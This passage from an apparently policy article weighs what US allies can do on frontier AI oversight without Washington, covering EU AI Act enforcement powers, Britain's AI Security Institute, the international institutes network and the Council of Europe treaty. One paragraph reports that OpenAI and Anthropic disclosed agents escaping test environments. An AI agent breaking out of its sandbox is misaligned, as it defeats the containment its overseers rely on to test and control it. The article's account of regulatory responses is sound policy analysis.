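Such a list doesn't have to belong to the G7. Seven rich countries make up a small part of the internet, and the best-documented foreign victim of the summer would have been outside the group. France's argument supports sharing reports as widely as possible, but its own proposal was too narrow to do that.

In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy connects the American system to other countries' "AI sovereignty", their ability to use and control AI without depending on a foreign government. Within weeks of the June order, Washington had influenced the release terms of two of the most powerful models. Foreign governments had no say, and their companies were among the customers who lost access. The French group might have given them some warning, but it couldn't have overruled the Commerce Department.

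### What allies can learn without Washington

Le Hénanff said that France would carry on with the other Europeans, who have stronger legal powers than the Force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and ask for the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

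These powers apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe, whether or not Washington approves. Developers also have to notify the Commission when a model's training reaches a set amount of computing power, so it can learn about a very large model before the public does.

Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the Commission. The Act defines these incidents mostly by the harm they cause, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a breach like the one in Australia might not qualify.

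The Commission may find it hard to apply the Act to testing incidents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents got out of test environments. But the Act generally excludes research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market, unless the testing is "in real world conditions". The companies can argue that the exclusion applies because they never meant to test in the real world, though the Commission can reply that their agents' escape made it real-world testing.

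France, Germany and Italy would benefit directly from what the Commission finds. Britain, Canada and Japan are outside the EU, but the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Including those three countries would take negotiation, and the Commission has no access to the NSA's results.

Britain has the most practical experience of testing. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs its own technical staff and publishes some of its research and testing software. The institute tested Fable 5 before the launch, which gave the British government direct knowledge of the model that the French government lacked. However, no law obliges developers to give the institute access to their models, and the directive of 12 June showed that the US government can cut off foreign testers' access along with everyone else's. Germany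 has since set up its own AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, but a new institute needs time to hire testers and win developers' trust.

The international network of these institutes is the closest thing to what France wanted for assessing models. Its founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the EU, along with Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They have run joint exercises to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. The first used a model that Meta had made freely available, so access wasn't a problem. These exercises are good preparation for comparing tests, but members would still need access to an unreleased American model to test what it can do.

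Australia's membership makes the network a better place than the G7 for warnings about incidents like the Medicare breach. But its members are mostly scientists who compare tests, and Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear about the breach in September. The members would first have to change how they work so that warnings reach people who can take a server offline the same night.

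The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the EU ratified in May, is less useful for this purpose. It might help someone whose rights an AI system has violated, but it gives no government a right to examine a frontier model. The treaty commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is in use, and it sets up regular meetings for them to exchange information. The United States signed it in 2024 under President Biden but hasn't ratified it, so it isn't bound by those duties. The treaty exempts national security work. It also excludes research on systems that aren't yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.
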